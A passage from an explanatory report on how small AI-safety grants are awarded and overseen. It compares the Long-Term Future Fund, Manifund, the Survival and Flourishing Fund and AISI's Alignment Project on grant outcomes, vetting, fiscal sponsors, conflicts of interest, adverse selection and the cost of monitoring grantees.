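| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He described this as a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent. If success means doing at least as well as expected, 11 of the 23 grants in his table succeeded (48 per cent by number and 41 per cent by money). Counting only the 17 grants with enough information raises the figure to 65 per cent. The missing information affects the rate more than the observed failures do, since the rate would be 39 per cent if all six unclear grants and all five omitted ones failed, and 79 per cent if they all succeeded.

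The verdicts are also relative to expectations, so a modest project that went to plan counts as a success. Sempere published two examples. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and their average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated this above expectations, but said the value depended mostly on whether the videos led viewers to become researchers or donors, which he couldn't measure. Vyacheslav Matyuhin received $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. He said the grant kept it open until 2020, when it became financially independent. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected.

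People who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better than the others. This suggests that inexperience hurts results, though a sample of 23 is small. Sempere noted that it pointed to a model in which people first work for free to show what they can do and get paid later. That model would exclude anyone who can't afford to work for free.

Sempere at first found the overall success rate disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. It might equally mean that the fund chose badly, because a bold fund and a careless one would both have many failures. They would differ in how much their best grants achieved, which his categories do not measure. He also had no category for projects that did harm, though a quick web search would probably not have revealed harm anyway.

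The results may not apply to later years, since the fund changed its managers and made many more grants. The April 2019 round was unusual even for its time, because an unexpected mid-round donation of about $715,000 led the fund to reopen applications for two weeks, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019). The extra money may have allowed the managers to fund projects they would otherwise have rejected.

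### How many results anyone knows

Sempere reached a verdict on 17 grants, about 2 per cent of the more than 820 that the Long-Term Future Fund made in its lifetime. Adding the seven grantees that Bergal singled out brings the share to about 3 per cent at most. The fund's detailed reports, which became rarer after 2021, contain much more about why managers approved grants than about what came of them. Bergal also stopped requiring grantees to agree to public reporting, so some grants don't appear in the fund's public database.

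Manifund publishes every grant, but its two reviews describe results for only eight of its 201 projects, or 4 per cent. These eight received about 15 per cent of the money because they include several of the larger grants. Grantees post more results in updates on Manifund's website, sometimes late. Hoogland (2026) filed the final report on Timaeus's second Manifund project in August 2026, more than a year after the funded work had stopped.

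When Sempere followed up some of the grantees he could find little about, he learned that they had produced work but had not published it or had put it where it was hard to find. The remaining 90-odd per cent of grants could therefore include successes as well as failures, and the well-known cases are weak evidence of the proportions. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants, the published figures record what evaluators expected within months, not what the projects later achieved.

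Sempere suggested basing evaluations on the reviews that grantees already sent to the charity behind the Long-Term Future Fund. That would take much less work than searching for each person online, and would cover people with no public profile. EA Funds has promised to assess impact in the Transformative AI Fund's quarterly reports, but the fund's earliest grants will have had only a few months to produce results by the time the first report comes out.

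## Oversight before, during and after a grant

Outsiders know little about what most small grants achieved, partly because funders ask for little once they have paid. Oversight means the checks on a grantee before, during and after a grant, and the consequences that follow from them. It takes five forms:

- Vetting comes before the decision. The funder reads the plan, talks to referees and looks for signs of dishonesty or possible harm.
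- Conditions on payment restrict what the money can pay for, or hold some of it back until the grantee finishes a stage of the work.
- Progress reports tell the funder what the grantee has done and spent.
- Governance covers the controls inside an organization: a board that can dismiss the founder, accounts that someone else examines, and a person other than the founder to whom staff can complain.
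- Consequences follow from what the checks find. A funder can stop paying, ask for money back, refuse another grant or warn other funders.

The four routes rely mainly on vetting and on later funding decisions. In the table, "on paper" means that a rule or power exists but there is little public evidence that anyone has used it.

| | Long-Term Future Fund | Speculation grants | Lightspeed Grants | Manifund regrants |
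|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Used: a fund manager investigates | Used: one speculator decides | Used: about five evaluators | Used: regrantor's judgement, then a staff check |
| Conditions on payment | Used: grant agreement | On paper: stated purpose only, where SFC pays | None known | Used: grant agreement |
| Progress reports | Used, but seldom public | On paper: depends on who pays | None known | Used: public updates, sometimes late |
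| Governance | None known | Used: charity status or a fiscal sponsor | None known | None known, apart from Manifund's role as sponsor |
| Consequences | Used: refusal of further grants | Used: verdict in the next full round | No second round | On paper: regrantor may lose a future budget |

Reporting is especially patchy at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants but leaves others to pay them. SFF (2026) tells applicants that the fund has no reporting requirements of its own after a recommendation, and that the organization making the grant will explain any it has. SFC's standard agreement for the grants it pays itself limits the money to a stated purpose unless SFC agrees to a change in writing. Another version has a blank for the reports SFC wants, so the requirements can differ between grantees. Even a thorough report to the payer may never reach the evaluators who judge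 the grantee's next application.

None of the four routes is known to require a complaints process for staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closest to a governance rule by requiring charity status or a sponsor, since an American charity needs a board and usually has to file a public annual return. But founders often choose the first board members, and a board of friends may be slow to dismiss a founder.

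### What a fiscal sponsor controls

For a project without charity status, the fiscal sponsor may be the only outside organization with a continuing duty to monitor how the money is spent. Six sponsors handled 21 of the 88 entries in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 results, and those 21 made up about a fifth of the $34.3 million it recommended. The amounts below include matching pledges and leave out the sponsors' own projects.

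| Sponsor | Entries | Recommended | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hack Foundation | 2 | $1.78 million | AI Policy Institute |
| Ashgro | 8, one of them shared | $1.61 million | AI Safety Camp, Catalyze Impact |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 4 | $1.20 million | John Wentworth, AI Lab Watch |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 2 | $1.09 million | Oxford China Policy Lab |
| Rethink Priorities | 2 | $0.90 million | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy |
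| Players Philanthropy Fund | 3 | $0.49 million | AI Standards Lab |

American law does not let a charity simply pass a donor's money to whomever the donor names. A charity that sponsors a project has to keep control over how the project uses the money, ensure it serves a charitable purpose and keep records to prove it. It also has to prevent insiders from enriching themselves, keep the money out of election campaigns and limit lobbying. It needs the power to refuse a payment to meet these obligations.

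These duties don't include judging the research. Suppose a sponsor receives $60,000 for a researcher to study language models for six months. It can check that $45,000 was spent on a reasonable salary and $15,000 on computing. The accounts would be in order even if the experiments were badly designed and nobody learned anything from them.

How much a sponsor knows about the way a project is managed depends on the arrangement between them. Some projects are legally part of the sponsor, which employs the staff and must handle their complaints as any employer would. Others are separate organizations that receive grants from the sponsor and hire their own staff. If the founder of a separate organization bullies an employee, the employee may have no reason to think the sponsor could help, and the sponsor may never hear of it. Even a sponsor that employs the staff does not have to ask whether the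 founder is a good manager.

An independent researcher needs an agreement with a sponsor before applying to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so the sponsor accepts the project before the fund's evaluators examine the research. An evaluator who sees a respected charity named as the sponsor might take this as an endorsement of the work, when the charity has agreed only to handle the money. Sponsors also commonly charge a percentage of the money they handle, which pays for the bookkeeping but gives them a reason to keep a troublesome project.

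### Why a badly run group might go unnoticed

Critics of the fast funders say that a badly run group could collect one grant after another without anyone finding out. They argue that nobody follows a grantee from year to year, that each funder assumes another has checked, and that founders are often friends of their funders.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund provides good evidence for the first premise. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, nobody there is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. Evaluators also lack, by default, the information about organizations that professional grantmakers have. Some evaluators, such as Zvi Mowshowitz, have returned, but their memories don't replace a file that every evaluator can read.

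The Long-Term Future Fund did better, because its managers often saw the same people again and knew how earlier grants had turned out. Its closure puts some of that knowledge at risk. Oliver Habryka and Caleb Parikh now evaluate for Lightcone Commons, but managers who left have taken their impressions of past grantees with them. Manifund keeps its proposals and updates online, so any later funder can look up a project's history, but nobody is assigned to do this.

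The second premise also has some direct evidence. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023), by Linchuan Zhang, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, collects examples of projects that looked better from outside than they did to an informed funder. It describes several donors who had funded projects because they were confident that the fund would do so anyway, only more slowly. When a colleague looked into these grants, he or she found that the fund had already rejected several of the projects, and doubted that some of the others would have met the fund's threshold.

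SFC created a similar risk by mistake. It asks a panel of organizations for opinions on proposed grants before deciding which to handle. These opinions are not binding, but SFC told speculators and evaluators in early messages that the panel could approve or veto grants, according to SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel*. The page attributes the error to confusion inside SFC, for which the chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, takes responsibility. There is no sign that a bad grant resulted, but an evaluator who believed the panel would catch problems later had less reason to look for them.

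Disclosures by Manifund's regrantors show that the third premise is true of many grants. But while a friend may overlook faults, they may also know of some that a stranger would never discover. Whether the friend's knowledge outweighs the bias depends largely on whether anyone else takes part in the decision.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that a badly run group could go unnoticed, not how many such groups exist.

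### Adverse selection

A new donor can face strong adverse selection if experienced funders have already funded most of the good projects. Suppose 100 projects apply to an experienced funder, and 30 of them are good. The funder accepts 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the others, 38 projects in all. Of the 62 it rejects, only 6 are good. A new donor who picks at random from the rejected projects has about a 10 per cent chance of finding a good one, compared with 30 per cent in the original pool.

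If the experienced funder has money for only half of the 38 projects it likes and chooses among them at random, the new donor faces 81 unfunded projects, of which 18 are good. The chance that an unfunded project is good then rises to 22 per cent. A rejection by the Long-Term Future Fund during its 2023 shortage was therefore weaker evidence against a project than a rejection when it had plenty of money. A reader of Linch's post asked how many rejections reflect a bad applicant, a bad proposal, a poor fit or a lack of money, but nobody in the discussion had figures.

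Linch describes promising applications with warning signs that a new donor without the right contacts could easily have missed. An academic presented a research idea as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field said it was a common line of inquiry. Another applicant used the language of AI safety and had endorsements from people in the field, but the managers could not tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. A third wanted to add an academic perspective that AI safety had neglected, but an acquaintance who knew the wider field found the applicant's published work lacking in rigour.

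The managers seldom publish such findings. They may have promised to keep information private, and a public rejection can look like an attack on someone with less power. Public rejections also take time to write, and the prospect of receiving one might discourage good people from applying. Linch also worried that other funders would copy the fund's subjective judgements. These are good reasons, but without the findings, a new funder has to guess why a project has no money.

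Avoiding every project that has no funder would be a mistake. Linch warned against this too, because funders make errors, and funders who all consult one another tend to make the same ones. A lack of funding is not a warning sign if a project has never applied anywhere, so regrantors have an advantage if they find people before those people start applying.

Austin Chen of Manifund argued, on the logic of hits-based giving, that the problem did not deserve much of his organization's effort. Jeff Kaufman replied that a grant can also do harm, for example by funding someone who alienates the public or handles dangerous information carelessly.

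Chen accepted that harm was possible and said that the answer depended on the numbers. He gave two imaginary sets of 100 projects. In one, a single project does 1,000 units of good and four do 100 units of harm each. In the other, two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each. The remaining projects achieve nothing. A funder can pay for all of them, or use a check that blocks some good projects along with the bad:

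| Policy | Chen's first set | Chen's second set |
|---|---|---|
| Fund everything | +600 | −1,000 |
| A poor check that blocks half of the good and half of the harmful projects | +300 | −500 |
| A better check that blocks a fifth of the good and four-fifths of the harmful projects | +720 | +1,000 |

Chen suspects that the first set is realistic. If it is, a poor check is worse than none, and even a better one adds only 20 per cent before subtracting its cost. In the second set, the better check turns a harmful programme into a very good one. Chen's view therefore depends on his belief, which he called an intuition, that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm.

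### Friends, mentors and housemates

A conflict of interest is a relationship that could bias a funder's judgement of an applicant or would make others suspect bias. EA Funds' draft rules for its managers covered romantic partners, close friends, close colleagues and housemates. A manager with such a tie had to tell the chair and by default stayed out of the discussion and the vote, though colleagues could still ask the manager for information.

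The rules allowed exceptions because the field was small. If the only available expert on a piece of research lived with the applicant, the fund could still use that expert's opinion after careful discussion. It preferred an evaluation from someone with a conflict of interest to no evaluation, or to a much worse one. Managers did not have to mention conflicts in their public reports, so donors could not see how often this happened. Open Philanthropy publishes a summary of its own policy, which also covers gifts and personal investments.

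In the S-Process, evaluators with a conflict cannot direct money to the organization concerned. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was one of six main-track evaluators in 2025, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,607,000 for his institute. Only $46,000 of this came from the main track and the other $1,561,000 came from the three evaluators in the freedom track, which is consistent with the rule. But one freedom-track evaluator and two main-track evaluators were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check their connections to any grantee.

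Manifund can't exclude such ties without giving up much of the point of regranting, so disclosure matters a lot. When Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, she wrote that she worked at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group working with Lightcone on new projects. Thomas Larsen added a conflict-of-interest note to his $10,000 grant to Lightcone. Manifund's index also lists $19,000 from Neel Nanda in May 2026 for a project called "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning", a name that suggests he was supervising the work. He was probably better placed than anyone to judge the researchers, but EA Funds' rules would have kept a manager in his position from voting, while at Manifund he could decide alone.

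Disclosing a conflict of interest takes one sentence and lets readers discount the regrantor's opinion, but it doesn't add a second person to evaluate the grant. A regrantor who openly funds a close friend is more honest than one who hides the friendship, but may be just as biased.

### What checks have caught

Funders rarely disclose what they know about failed grantees, for the same reasons that they keep quiet about rejections. Linch's examples are useful because they describe what managers found, but Linch anonymized them, changed some details and merged some cases, and the people concerned can't give their side. The examples therefore can't prove misconduct by any particular group, and none describes the collapse of a newly funded organization. They are better evidence of which checks work on which problems.

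One applicant had produced nothing with an earlier research grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, not even a negative result, and never explained why. A required report would have exposed this sooner. But if the fund had paid the whole grant in advance, a report would not have saved any of that money, and the fund remembered enough about the first grant to refuse a second without one.

In another case, a fund manager heard rumours about an applicant, investigated, and found enough warning signs about the person's integrity to reject the application. Linch's examples of such signs include credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data, broken contracts and harm to people at work. A funder would find few of these in financial accounts but might learn of most of them from former colleagues, though only by asking people the applicant did not suggest.

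A manager learned of a third problem from another funder. The application form showed that this funder had rejected the applicant, and the manager needed only one enquiry to learn that it had done so because of serious doubts about the project leader's professional competence. The work was in a sensitive field, where incompetence could do harm.

Linch also described a case in which waiting for an investigation would have delayed a good project for no benefit. Linch had some milder worries about an applicant and began to investigate, but another funder had already paid, apparently without doing the same checks. As far as Linch could later tell, none of the worries came true.

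Many of the projects in the post later got money from other funders or private donors. Linch doesn't say how many or what became of them, so outsiders can't tell how often the second funder was careless rather than the first mistaken.

### The cost of monitoring

Funders can reasonably argue that close monitoring of small grants isn't worth its cost. If a staff member paid $100 an hour spends 20 hours reading reports and talking to the grantee, the monitoring costs $2,000. That is 0.08 per cent of a $2.5 million grant, but 8 per cent of a $25,000 grant and about a third of the median regrant in Manifund's 2025 cycle.

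Fund managers' time may be harder to find than money. The Long-Term Future Fund made 263 grants in the year to March 2023. Spending 20 hours on each would have taken 5,260 hours, but its part-time managers had perhaps 2,300 hours a year for all their work.

Monitoring can still pay for itself if it stops enough bad spending. Suppose the funder holds back half of each grant and can cancel that half if the work is going badly. On a $25,000 grant, a cancellation saves $12,500, so $2,000 of monitoring recovers its cost if it leads to a justified cancellation in 16 per cent of cases. On a $2.5 million grant, the same $2,000 is recovered at 0.16 per cent. This calculation leaves out harm to staff and the public, which would justify more monitoring, and the grantee's time, which would justify less.

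Defenders can also point out that the next funding decision acts as a check at no extra cost. Someone who lives on six-month grants has to show results twice a year. Linch thought mediocre results from an earlier grant were perhaps the most common of the listed reasons for rejection, so the Long-Term Future Fund used this check.

Reviewing past work when a grantee reapplies works well if the same funder is deciding and the grantee has had time to produce something. Lightspeed never held a second round, and the Long-Term Future Fund has closed, so many of their grantees will never be judged by the same people again. A grantee whose project was unsuccessful may also not reapply, in which case the funder learns nothing unless it asks.

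#### Growth on other people's endorsements

The check is weakest when a group grows faster than it produces results. Suppose a regrantor gives a new group $25,000 in January. A second funder gives $150,000 in April, partly because the regrantor endorsed the group, and a third gives $600,000 in August because two good funders have already paid. The group has passed three funding decisions in eight months, but it may not have finished any work that anyone could judge it by.

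The value of those three decisions depends on how independent they were. Suppose half of new groups are well run, and each funder approves 80 per cent of the well-run groups and 40 per cent of the others. After one approval, the chance that a group is well run is two in three. If three funders investigate independently and all approve, the chance rises to eight in nine. If the second and third just follow the first, it stays at two in three, even though the group now has 31 times its original grant.

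The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Timaeus $455,000 before the six-month project that Manifund's regrantors had funded was over. The fund's evaluators could therefore judge the team, the plan and the early work, but not the finished project. The outcome was good in this case.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $311,000 for SaferAI in the 2025 round, including a $111,000 matching pledge, after Richardson had questioned whether SaferAI's leaders could manage rapid growth. The evaluators may have looked into this concern and dismissed it, or may never have heard of it. There is no public evidence that SaferAI was badly managed. But whoever makes the next funding decision is unlikely to consider a concern about management unless someone passes it on, and a matching pledge encourages more donors to rely on the evaluators' opinion.

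The defence is strong for a lone researcher on $25,000, since the worst likely outcome is a few wasted months. It is much weaker for a group that has grown from two people to ten in a year, because a bad manager can harm its employees and 20 hours of monitoring would use very little of its budget.

### The Alignment Project's staged review

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried a much stricter approach. Its Alignment Project, a fund backed by governments, companies and philanthropists, offered £50,000 to £1 million per project in 2025. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage review. Applicants first sent a short outline, with 500 words on the problem and 200 on the budget. AISI checked eligibility and scored the outlines for relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and the team's ability to deliver.

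Applicants who passed then worked with one of AISI's researchers, called a research sponsor, to improve the full proposal. The sponsor did not sit on the panel that judged it. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that this was to avoid bias from someone who has become the project's advocate. At Manifund, the person who helps shape a project is often the one who decides to fund it.

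AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, so it could limit detailed review to about one applicant in eight. Decisions were still due 56 to 70 days after the deadline, compared with about five months at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

AISI verifies applicants' legal registration and finances, and rejects any that seem financially unstable or likely to commit fraud. It considers reviewers' conflicts of interest from the first stage. Grantees typically have a monthly call with their research sponsor and report on agreed measures, and AISI monitors larger and longer projects more closely. Grantees also submit a final report. If a grantee can't finish the work, AISI holds a formal review and can end the funding or ask for some of it back.

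AISI normally pays each month for work already done, once it has a report on the agreed milestones. To see how this limits losses, suppose a project costs $10,000 a month for a year and collapses after three months:

| Payment method | Unspent money in the grantee's account | Money the grantee needs at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in advance | $90,000 | None |
| Half in advance, half after six months | $30,000 | None |
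| Monthly, after the work | None | At least $10,000 |

Payment in arrears protects the funder best but requires the grantee to have savings. A researcher with two months of savings would have spent half of them by the time the first payment was due, and all of them if paperwork delayed it by another month. AISI can make one payment in advance in exceptional cases. It also pairs independent researchers with a host organization that receives the grant, and a host with reserves can pay salaries until the money arrives.

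The Alignment Project is a poor replacement for the fast funders. Lead applicants need an employment contract with the host organization for the length of the grant, so a doctoral student usually can't lead a project. AISI also warned career changers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence of earlier work in the field. The Alignment Project's average grant was roughly £450,000, more than ten times the Long-Term Future Fund's. Monthly calls make sense at that size but would be excessive for a $6,000 regrant.

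No one has shown that the stricter process produces better research. Governance also gets less attention than money. AISI's published guidance sets no rules about boards or staff complaints, and appears to leave these to the host. Universities usually have procedures for both, but a small nonprofit may not. Few grantees may ever face a second decision by the same panel, because AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

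### Cheap remedies

A small funder could adopt some parts of this system with little effort. Separating the advocate from the judge takes some of one colleague's time, and paying in two halves takes one extra transfer. In the example above, splitting the payment would cut the unspent money at risk from $90,000 to $30,000 without requiring the grantee to have savings.

Application forms can also ask where else people have applied and what happened. The Long-Term Future Fund's form asked about Open Philanthropy, and Linch wanted a standard list of relevant funders. An applicant could lie, but that would be risky because funders in the field know one another.

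Funders can then ask each other for the reasons. When Scott Alexander suggested a private channel for this in 2023, Linch said the fund was working on something similar. Parikh added that it had already been exchanging information with one team at Open Philanthropy for about a year, but that data protection made this difficult for most applications. Manifund had consulted the Long-Term Future Fund or Lightspeed on only 2 of its first 20 or so grants. Chen thought such checks were worthwhile for grants above about $50,000, but that for smaller ones they took too much time and delayed the applicant's money. He added that they are easier for funders that work in rounds, which can send a colleague one list of 40 names instead of interrupting them 40 times.

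Chen's threshold would work better if it applied to the total a project has received. In the 2025 cycle, AI Digest, which makes interactive explanations of AI, collected $97,000 from four regrantors in grants of $32,000 or less, so a threshold for single grants would have missed it. Manifund's index lists eight projects that received more than $50,000 in total. Together they received about $1.1 million, more than half of the cycle's money. Spending 20 hours on each would cost $16,000, about 1.4 per cent of what they received, and would catch groups that grow through many small grants.

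When funders share accusations privately, a false rumour could cut someone off from every possible source of funding without giving them a chance to reply. One commenter on Linch's post objected that if an accusation is too uncertain or too personal to publish, funders should hesitate to share it privately. The commenter wanted funders to state proven misconduct publicly and to make their own judgements about everything else.

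Linch proposed a narrower rule, under which funders would not tell one another that an application merely fell below their threshold, or repeat what an applicant said in confidence. They would share the results of investigations into someone's character, their opinion of work that other funders can't see, and expert advice from outside the other funder's field. Linch would share only the conclusion unless there was consent to share the underlying information too. The rule would stop most gossip about ordinary rejections, but an applicant could still lose a grant because of an accusation they never heard.

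Another reader was uncomfortable with funders sharing anything they would not tell the applicant. Limiting funders to what they would tell the applicant would let people correct mistakes, but it would also discourage a frightened employee from reporting a founder, unless the funder could describe the complaint without revealing its source. Chen suggested a channel where only funders could write but anyone could read, since he would be happy to share about 97 per cent of his comments. The other 3 per cent would probably include the most serious accusations, which funders would still need to discuss privately, with a fair way to hear the other side.
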